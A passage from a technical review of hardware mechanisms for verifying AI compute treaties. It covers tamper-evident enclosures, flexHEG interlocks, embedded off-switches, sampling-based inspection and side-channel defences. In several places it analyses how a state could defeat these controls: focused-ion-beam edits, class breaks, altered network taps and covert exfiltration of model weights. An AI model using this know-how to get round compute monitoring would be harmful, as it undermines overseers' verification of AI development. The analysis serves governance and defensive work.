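The same method gives an estimate of about 0.5% for encrypting the link to the rest of the machine and about 11% for encrypting the memory traffic. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption more efficiently. VentureBeat describes the Vera Rubin rack as encrypting all its NVLink traffic, which suggests that NVIDIA now considers the overhead acceptable.

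Encryption does not prevent attacks through the power cables. Several of the chip attacks described earlier worked by disturbing the supply voltage, and the Prover controls the equipment that powers the accelerator. The enclosure would therefore have to contain voltage regulators and sensors that can handle more than a kilowatt per chip.

### From the chip to the building

A larger enclosure covers more of the vulnerable wiring, but technicians have to enter it more often. In Meta's Llama 3 training run, hardware faults caused interruptions at a rate of roughly 0.15 per accelerator per year. The table applies that rate to enclosures of different sizes.

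| Boundary | Accelerators inside | Hardware interruptions a year | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip package | 1 | 0.15 | The factory can fit it, and an attacker probably needs a focused ion beam (FIB) | Little room for sensors, and each model needs its own design |
| Board | 2 | 0.3 | Can cover the host processor and its memory | Cooling and cables differ between models |
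| Tray | 4 | 0.6 | Can follow standard dimensions and fit existing machines | NVLink cables leave the enclosure |
| Rack | 72 | 11 | Covers the NVLink network | One breach exposes 72 accelerators |
| Building | Thousands | Several a day for 16,000 | Needs the least new hardware | The Prover's staff work inside |

These rates probably overstate how often accelerators need repair, because a restart clears some faults. They also come from an older generation of accelerator. At these rates, a rack would have about 44 interruptions in four years. If a quarter of them were permanent failures, a rack that nobody could open would need 11 spare accelerators, or 15% more hardware. Petrie and Aarne think spares would work better in NVIDIA's racks, where every accelerator connects to central switches, than in Google's grid layout, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others. They guess that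 developers would accept an extra cost of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy regulations, and 20% with high-level political support.

False alarms would affect about the same number of accelerators whether each accelerator or each rack had its own enclosure. Suppose each enclosure averages one false alarm per thousand years of operation. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators in separate enclosures would then have 100 false alarms a year. With one enclosure per rack of 72 accelerators, the fleet would have about 1.4 false alarms a year, which would again affect about 100 accelerators. The parties could tolerate that rate if an alarm only summons an inspector. If it destroys the hardware, the owner loses millions of dollars' worth of accelerators a year.

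Strong protection already exists at the scale of a building, but it guards against outsiders rather than the owner. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes facilities that would protect AI models from foreign states and concludes that developers could build them today with proven technology. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for radio-shielded racks and double-door entrances that stop intruders from following staff inside.

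Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that both sides watch everything that enters or leaves a data centre, as inspectors did at missile plants. They estimate this would take less than two years to set up. The monitoring would help against smuggled hardware but would not stop a technician inside from opening a server.

### How flexHEG would use an enclosure

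FlexHEG, which pairs a guarantee processor with a secure enclosure, is the most developed design for a monitored accelerator. An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), set out the main parts, and Petrie and Aarne worked out the engineering options in 2025.

In their preferred version, the guarantee processor is part of an "interlock", a component that all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass through. The interlock encrypts traffic and controls which other accelerators can read it. Its designers can treat the accelerator as a black box, so they need less help from NVIDIA. The enclosure is meant to prevent data from taking any other route.

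The interlock could, for example, count the operations that went into training a model. A simple running total would count some work twice. If accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back, A might add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. FlexHEG instead labels the data with a list of each accelerator's own operations, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. A list covering a million accelerators would take up about 30 megabytes.

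The guarantee processor also needs a way to check that the accelerator did the work it declared. Petrie and Aarne suggest repeating a small sample of the calculations, which would take about 1/192 of a Blackwell accelerator's computing power.

They favour putting the interlock for existing machines in the network card, which technicians can replace. The card can monitor traffic between racks but not the NVLink traffic within one. It can read the accelerator's memory directly, but a sophisticated attacker may be able to falsify those readings because they pass through several other components. A large training run would still have to use the network between racks, so the card could detect the violations that matter most to a treaty. Ansari points out that putting one processor between the accelerator and the outside world creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published the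 effect on performance.

### Leaving a trace or destroying the chip

A flexHEG enclosure that only has to reveal tampering probably needs neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne consider revealing tampering sufficient for verification. Against an overt adversary, the enclosure also has to disable the accelerator.

Petrie and Aarne list three ways to disable a chip. Charged capacitors could send a damaging voltage through it, which would suit existing accelerators because it would not require changing the die. Antifuses spread through the die could permanently alter its circuits, but the manufacturer would have to design them in. A reactive material on the chip's surface could destroy the chip with heat, though they consider this approach more experimental.

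The only published test of physically destroying an accelerator appears to be in *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025), the description of a security conference talk. Small explosive charges were tested on NVIDIA's P100 in eight arrangements. Four destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three had little or no clear effect. A chip that comes loose in one piece may still hold a readable key in its fuses. The tests did not include a tamper sensor or an attacker trying to prevent the explosion, so they show only that explosives can destroy the chip once triggered.

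Self-destruction also makes the battery problem worse. An HSM with a flat battery loses its keys, but the manufacturer can in principle load new ones. The 2024 memo proposes a circuit that needs power to keep the destructive mechanism from firing, so an attacker could not disarm it by draining the battery. With that design, a flat battery in a warehouse would destroy the accelerator. A rival that learned how to trigger the mechanism could also sabotage a whole fleet.

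### Thousands of locks on one chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading protection across the die instead of relying on a single barrier. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small "security blocks", each controlling a simple but essential function, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right.

When the chip starts, every block has a usage allowance of zero. The block generates a random number and sends it to an outside authority, which returns a signed licence for that number. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Each operation reduces the allowance by one, and when it reaches zero, the block stops its part of the chip. An old licence cannot be reused because the random number changes each time. The block stores only a public key, which an attacker could read but not use to sign new licences.

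Petrie estimates that a block needs about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari thinks this budget looks tight once designers add protection against voltage glitches and power measurements, which takes up considerable space on smart cards.

Redundancy is meant to force an attacker with a FIB to make thousands of edits without ruining the chip. If each edit independently leaves the chip working with probability *p*, the chance of surviving *n* edits is *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 99.9%, a chip would survive 1,000 edits 37% of the time, but 10,000 edits only about once in 22,000 attempts. At ten minutes an edit, 10,000 edits would take one instrument 69 days. The values for *p* and the time per edit are illustrative, because nobody has published real ones for a chip like this.

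An attacker might not need to edit every block. Petrie writes in one place that the attacker has to get past every block and in another that a majority would be enough. The difference matters because manufacturers already sell accelerators with some faulty sections switched off, so an attacker may be able to do useful work on a partly damaged chip. Petrie also argues that chips from generations below 7 nm have features too small for most FIB tools. But generation names like "7 nm" do not give the true size of the wires, and an attacker can look for a wider wire higher in the chip.

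The calculation also assumes that the blocks fail independently, but a stolen licensing key would unlock all of them, and a shared design flaw might too. Petrie proposes dividing control of the key among several parties and mixing blocks of different designs, including some that use no cryptography. Mixing designs would reduce the risk of a class break, in which one attack defeats every block, but a foundry working for the Prover could still leave out or weaken all of them.

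The blocks only control whether a chip runs. A Prover with valid licences could still train a forbidden model unless the blocks also checked the workload, which Petrie leaves to future work. The blocks would therefore complement a guarantee processor instead of replacing it.

The proposed design has not been built. Tests on a small chip with a hundred blocks would answer the most important questions: how long a skilled FIB operator takes to bypass one block, how often the chip survives the attempt, whether one voltage glitch can upset many blocks at once, and how many blocks an attacker must defeat to get useful work from the chip.

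### What exists so far

TamperSec, a start-up, is developing enclosures for AI hardware that detect intrusion with sensor layers and conductive tracks. It aims to stop attackers from altering chips at nanometre scale, extracting secrets or disabling governance mechanisms. Scher and Thiergart cite its work in their entries on tamper-evident and tamper-proof chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a 2026 work by Happel on tamper-proof enclosures for accelerators, although its own design avoids chips that both sides must trust.

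Other groups have built parts of a system, such as the flexHEG prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention, which monitors an accelerator's power use. Power readings alone do not protect the monitor from its owner. The 2024 memo predicted "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published an independent attack test of any enclosure built for an AI accelerator, including TamperSec's. The closest public evidence still comes from Immler and colleagues, who drilled covers, and Staat and colleagues, who probed servers. Neither experiment involved anything like a 1,200-watt chip.

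*AI Security Priorities* (2026) lists an accelerator module inside a tamper-resistant enclosure among the things researchers still need to develop. It also calls for specifications that go beyond FIPS 140-3, which was not explicitly designed with nation-state attackers in mind.

### Why the experts' ratings differ

Without test results, forecasts depend on expert judgement. RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, each published an influential early study in 2024. Ansari summarises their findings and adds a four-point scale based on technology readiness levels, which run from 1 (a basic idea) to 9 (a proven system).

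| Source | What it assesses | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, as Ansari reports it | Security features in the H100 | They do not protect the accelerator itself from physical attack |
| CNAS, as Ansari reports it | On-chip governance mechanisms | 18 months to 4 years of development, then 4 years to spread widely |
| Scher and Thiergart | Tamper-evident chips | High feasibility, 1–5 years |
| Scher and Thiergart | Tamper-proof chips | Medium feasibility, 1–5 years |
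| Scher and Thiergart | FlexHEG | Medium feasibility, 2–5 years |
| Petrie and Aarne | Best current enclosures against a state | A state can likely defeat them, at an unknown cost per device |
| Ansari | FlexHEG and embedded off-switches | "Requires R&D" (readiness level 2–3) |

Scher and Thiergart sound much more optimistic than Ansari, but they rate how feasible the technology is, while Ansari rates how far each design has progressed, regardless of what governments might be willing to spend. Scher and Thiergart's "high" rating means that they know of no major technological obstacle, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing innovation in a year. They assume political commitment comparable to the US response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also count cameras and seals, which already exist, as ways to make chips tamper-evident.

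Petrie and Aarne's warning is about how well an enclosure resists attack, which a readiness level does not measure. An enclosure could reach mass production and still fail to withstand an attack by a national laboratory.

All of these ratings are opinions, and Scher and Thiergart say they have low confidence in most of theirs. The ratings are also not fully independent. *AI Security Priorities* gives the same range of 18 months to 4 years that CNAS gave two years earlier, so its estimate adds little evidence. The unchanged range may also mean that the expected finish date has moved back by two years.

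### How long deployment would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to all leading accelerator designs. They add Epoch AI's estimate of 2.7 to 3.9 years for the previous generation to stop being useful at the frontier, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A manufacturer that started in January 2027 would finish this transition between autumn 2030 and late 2034. The CNAS figures imply a similar total of 5.5 to 8 years.

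Both estimates depend on how quickly companies buy new chips. Petrie and Aarne cite a 2.3-fold annual growth in NVIDIA's installed computing power. At that rate, unprotected accelerators would fall to about a tenth of installed computing power 2.7 years after protected ones replaced them in production. If growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, this would take five and a half years.

Retrofitting would avoid most of this wait. Petrie and Aarne think a small team could adapt existing seals, locks and cameras into a tamper-evident enclosure with 2 to 10 person-years of work, and have it ready for use within one to three years. They estimate that a full retrofitted flexHEG would take two to four years if it proves easy to integrate, and that the whole project would cost $10 million to $100 million. IFP, a US think tank, has published a proposal for a three-year programme costing about $30 million,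 which would aim for a prototype at readiness level 5 or 6. Industry would then have to develop the finished product.

Retrofitting would also cover accelerators in countries that cannot buy NVIDIA's newest models, and chips from manufacturers that refuse to cooperate. But an attacker can separate an added monitor from an accelerator more easily than a monitor built into the die. The Prover will have had sole control of the hardware for months or years before inspectors arrive. A new enclosure cannot undo earlier changes to the chip or make copied keys secret again, so inspectors would need to examine a sample of the accelerators and supervise the creation of new keys before closing the enclosures.

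## Cost and detection models: when imperfect protection is enough

A state could probably defeat the best enclosures now on sale, but a treaty may still be able to use them. A thief targeting a bank may need to open only one HSM, whereas a Prover gains very little computing power from opening one accelerator. It has to open many more, and an inspector who picks out any one of them can expose the whole violation.

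This argument applies only to violations that need a lot of hardware. Koopmanschap and Barten base their comparison of agreements on a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so 1,000 of them running at 40% of capacity would take about five months to do 10²⁵ operations, the point at which the EU's AI Act presumes a model poses a systemic risk.

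### What a random sample can find

Suppose the Prover has altered a share *p* of its chips, and an inspection recognises an altered chip with probability *s*. A randomly chosen chip exposes the violation only if it is altered and the inspector notices, which has a probability of *ps*. The chance that it exposes nothing is 1 − *ps*, and the chance that *n* chips in a row expose nothing is (1 − *ps*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one discovery is therefore

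*P* = 1 − (1 − *ps*)ⁿ

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* uses the same formula but assumes that inspectors never miss an altered chip. If a Prover has altered 1,000 of its 100,000 chips and inspectors sample 300, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is *P* = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If inspectors recognise only three in ten altered chips, *P* = 1 − 0.997³⁰⁰, or about 59%.

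| Altered chips out of 100,000 | Chance of discovery with 300 inspections, *s* = 1 | Same, *s* = 0.3 | Inspections needed for a 95% chance, *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | About 30 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 59% | About 300 |
| 100 | 26% | 9% | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 95,000 |

Nobody has measured *s* for an accelerator. The seals defeated at Los Alamos and the cell swaps that inspectors missed on a 28 nm chip are reasons not to assume *s* is close to 1.

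Inspectors can make up for a low *s* by inspecting repeatedly. If they check a fresh sample of 300 every three months and *s* = 0.3, the chance of discovery reaches 84% after two rounds and 97% after four. But a five-month training run would end before the third round.

The formula assumes that inspectors choose chips at random and that the Prover cannot swap a chip between its selection and its inspection. It also assumes that each chip returns to the pool after inspection, which makes almost no difference for a sample of 300 from 100,000. The weakest assumption is that inspectors have an independent chance of recognising each altered chip. A Prover would probably use one method on all 1,000, so inspectors who cannot see its traces on one chip will miss them on the others too. If *s* = 0.3 is instead the chance that the inspectors' technique works on this kind of alteration at all, the chance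 of discovery is 0.3 × 95%, or about 29%, and a larger sample cannot raise it above 30%. A treaty might therefore gain more from adding a second inspection technique than from doubling the sample.

Inspectors will also sometimes flag a chip that nobody has touched. If they did so in 1 of every 100 inspections, a sample of 300 from an honest Prover would produce at least one false alarm 95% of the time. To keep that chance below 5%, the error rate would have to be under about 1 in 6,000. If a Prover can pass off detected tampering as a malfunction, inspections deter less, but a Verifier that treats every fault as cheating will soon wreck the agreement. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem and wants the parties to study typical false alarms in advance and agree on steps for investigating them, but does not specify the procedure.

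Imperfect detection can still deter cheating. If *P* is the probability of detection, *G* is what the Prover gains by cheating undetected, and *L* is what it loses if caught, then the Prover should expect a net loss from cheating when *PL* is greater than (1 − *P*)*G*. At *P* = 59%, that is true once *L* is more than about 0.7 times *G*.

### When one altered chip is enough

If one extracted key is enough for the violation, the Prover needs to alter only one chip in 100,000, and 300 perfect inspections have a 0.3% chance of finding it. To deter cheating, the Prover's loss from being discovered would have to be more than 330 times its gain. The real chance of detection is even lower, because the Prover can extract the key from a spare chip and throw the chip away before an inspector arrives.

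An accelerator's own identity key does not give a Prover this much, but a shared key or the manufacturer's certifying key might. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) adds that stealing a powerful AI model from protected hardware may require compromising only one device, and that a few compromised devices would be enough to fine-tune or run a model in forbidden ways on a small scale. Sampling can therefore support a limit on large training runs much better than it can support a rule about who may hold a model.

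### Whether attacks scale

Judging by published figures, a state could afford to alter 1,000 chips one by one, although Ansari considers editing or probing thousands this way economically implausible even for a state. Suppose each alteration takes ten hours on a focused ion beam (FIB) and half the attempts ruin the chip. The Prover would need 2,000 attempts, costing $7.3 million in instrument time at the $365 an hour that a university charges with staff. It would also lose 1,000 accelerators worth perhaps $30,000 each, bringing the total to about $37 million. Ten instruments running around the clock could finish the work in 12 weeks. Petrie designed the embedded off-switches to withstand a secret project with far more to spend, $1 billion.

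The ten hours and the survival rate are guesses, and a better design could make the attack take longer and ruin more chips. If an attacker had to make 10,000 edits to each chip at ten minutes an edit, 1,000 chips would keep about 190 instruments busy for a year, even if every chip survived. If the attack were any less demanding, the risk of discovery would deter a state more than the expense would. The ruined chips add to that risk only if somebody counts them. Aarne and Petrie suggest sending failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, and having each device log when it was switched off so that inspectors can ask why.

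A class break removes most of the attack's cost per chip. It may also be a firmware exploit that leaves no trace, in which case *s* is zero and so is *P*, even if the Prover has compromised its entire fleet. Aarne and Petrie find it hard to rule out such a flaw. If the flaw is in the silicon, the parties may have to replace the hardware, which Baker and colleagues estimate would cost $120 billion for 4 million H100s.

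Automation would make attacks cheaper to develop. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) surveys how language models can help designers identify which parts of a chip need protection, work out how someone might attack them, and plan tests. An attacker could use the same capabilities to look for weaknesses. Robots might also do some of the bench work. But the Prover would still need as many altered chips, so sampling would detect tampering as well as before unless the automated methods left fainter traces.

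Automation may do more harm to detection that relies on people. If each of 300 specialists had an independent 1% chance of exposing a tampering project, the project would have a 95% chance of being exposed, by the same arithmetic as for the chips. With 30 specialists, the chance falls to 26%. Baker and colleagues rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work for three of their six verification layers, and they warn that AI could reduce the number of people who know enough to talk.

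Supply-chain compromise is the clearest exception to the scaling argument, as Ansari recognises. A foundry that alters its masks alters every chip, so any chip inspectors pick will be altered, but they may have no technique for recognising the alteration. Aarne and Petrie would put representatives of each bloc in the factories and test one in every thousand finished devices. If 1,000 devices were compromised, the sample would include at least one 63% of the time. They would also assign devices to customers at random, so that a Prover could not arrange to buy a bad batch. They think these measures would make production a harder target than the finished devices. That is plausible for a small batch of altered chips, but random assignment does not help if every chip is altered.

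### Open withdrawal and binding limits

Sampling does not deter a government that has decided to leave the agreement, because such a government can expel the inspectors and use all 100,000 accelerators. People who want an agreement to bind states in future therefore argue that it needs tamper response.

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement. Under a verification-based agreement, accelerators report what they do but run whatever their owner chooses. Under a ruleset-based agreement, accelerators block forbidden work and accept new rules only if all or most of the participating states have signed them. Each set of rules might expire after three months, and an accelerator without a current set would lock. A state that left the agreement would have to break into its own chips to keep using them. If one technician could unlock one accelerator a day, 1,000 technicians would need 100 days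 to unlock a fleet of 100,000, which would give other states some time to react.

A class break would turn this advantage into a danger. The state that found it could free its whole fleet at once while its rivals' chips still obeyed the rules. Under a verification-based agreement, the rivals could abandon the limits as soon as they detected cheating. Aarne and Petrie think this probably makes verification-based agreements more stable, and they support the claim with a simple model. Cheating is not worthwhile if

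*W* × (1 − *D*) × *q* < 1

where *W* is the value of winning an AI race compared with keeping the agreement, *D* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that whoever cheats first wins. With *W* = 1.5 and *D* = 10%, the agreement holds as long as *q* is below 74%. With *W* = 2, the limit falls to 56%. Quick detection keeps *q* close to 50%, while a secret class break could push it much higher.

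The inputs are guesses, and in the model, losing the race is no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this can make cheating look less tempting than it is. They also make an exception if a few hours of unrestricted computing could give one side a decisive advantage. Only chips that enforce the rules themselves would help then, but Aarne and Petrie do not consider this plausible at present.

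### Tamper evidence plus inspection

Ansari, Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure only needs to leave evidence of tampering that inspectors can find when they check compliance with current rules. Aarne and Petrie would add a register of every relevant chip and its owner, random on-site inspections, and cameras that record who touches the machines. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes a similar combination for a whole data centre: attestation from its machines, tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can access, and verifiable control over who enters.

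This approach could be ready soonest, but it depends heavily on *s*. Taking 300 accelerators apart would cost about $9 million at $30,000 each, or 0.3% of the value of a fleet of 100,000. Imaging 300 whole dies would take far too long at the speeds achieved so far, so most inspections would have to focus on the enclosure and perhaps the small part of the die that holds the security processor. Inspectors would also have to check the surrounding servers' memory slots for interposers.

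### Monitoring without trusted accelerators

Cankaya prefers to assume that the Prover controls everything inside the accelerators, so the design monitors the cables that connect them to the outside world.

A splitter in each optical fibre copies the traffic to a network tap, a simple device that computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the data and sends only the fingerprint to the Verifier. The Prover keeps the data. Later, the Verifier picks fingerprints at random, and the Prover must feed the matching data into a small, isolated computer cluster inside its own facility. The cluster contains at least three sets of machines, one that the Prover trusts, one that the Verifier trusts and one from a third party. Each set repeats the declared calculation, and a result leaves the cluster only if all the sets produce the same one. The Prover fails the check if it cannot produce data that matches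 the fingerprint. Both sides have to trust the splitters, but these are strands of glass fused together, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

The Verifier samples pieces of work instead of chips, so it can make many more checks. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 accelerators that answers 17 billion requests a day. Ten accelerators could produce cryptographic proofs for about 1,100 randomly chosen answers a day, each showing that the answer came from the declared model. If every proof succeeded, the Verifier could be 95% confident that no more than 0.28% of the requests broke the rules. That could still be 48 million requests a day, so this sampling cannot rule out rare violations either. The estimate uses proof speeds measured on a fairly small model, and larger models would take more computation to check.

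The taps are useless if data can get out another way. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), surveys these other routes, including radio, power cables, hidden fibres, and sound carried by metal or cooling water. Its defences are meant to limit leaks to a few kilobits a second rather than block them all, because smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters at 5 kilobits a second would take more than three years.

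In MIRI's example, a sheet-metal enclosure surrounds eight racks, with radio jammers inside and filters on the power cables. Cooling water falls through open air in a transparent tank, and this gap interrupts sound and hidden cables. A tempered glass plate under each rack shatters if someone drills from below. Guards control the building, and inspectors arrive unannounced to look for hidden transmitters.

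MIRI estimates that the parts cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks, or about 0.1–0.5% of the racks' value. For 100,000 accelerators, the total is $6 million to $26 million. Guards and inspections cost extra, and taking apart a sample of ten racks could destroy $40 million of hardware, which is more than the total for parts. The estimate comes from three weeks of research, and MIRI could not determine the price of mass-produced power filters, which manufacturers now make mostly by hand. It is also unsure whether even destructive inspections would favour the Verifier if the Prover had hidden equipment in components during manufacture. It expects the parties to build a prototype and attack it before they rely on the design.

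IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* takes the opposite view, arguing that monitoring is hard to secure unless the protection starts in the AI hardware, because otherwise there are many cheap ways to undermine it. Baker and colleagues see weaknesses in both approaches. Security features inside accelerators compete with performance and are hard to replace if they fail. Outside monitors have to infer what a chip is doing, and the Verifier needs the decryption keys if the traffic is encrypted. Tapping every link between accelerators would also require changes to proprietary hardware. Taps at the edge of a group of racks avoid that problem, but they can't detect work whose results stay inside the group.

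The taps need tamper protection too, because a Prover could alter one to make it ignore selected traffic. MIRI says that every barrier and sensor in its design needs guarding for the same reason. Cankaya and colleagues assume that someone is physically monitoring the facility. Cankaya doubts that tamper protection alone will stop a highly capable state in the near future, if ever, and would use cameras, sensors or guards of mixed backgrounds to watch the equipment. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* already calls for protected cable runs in its secure facilities, but to keep outsiders away from the owner's data.

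Taps should still be easier to protect than accelerators. They can be simple devices that run no software, and the Verifier can supply them. There would also be far fewer of them. With ten monitored links for every eight racks, a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would need fewer than 2,000 taps, so inspectors could examine every one instead of relying on a sample that might miss an altered tap. An attacker could practise on a replica, but would then have to get past the guards and make the altered tap produce fingerprints that still matched when the Verifier checked them months later. Cankaya's list of unsolved problems includes installing the taps securely and supplying them with power.
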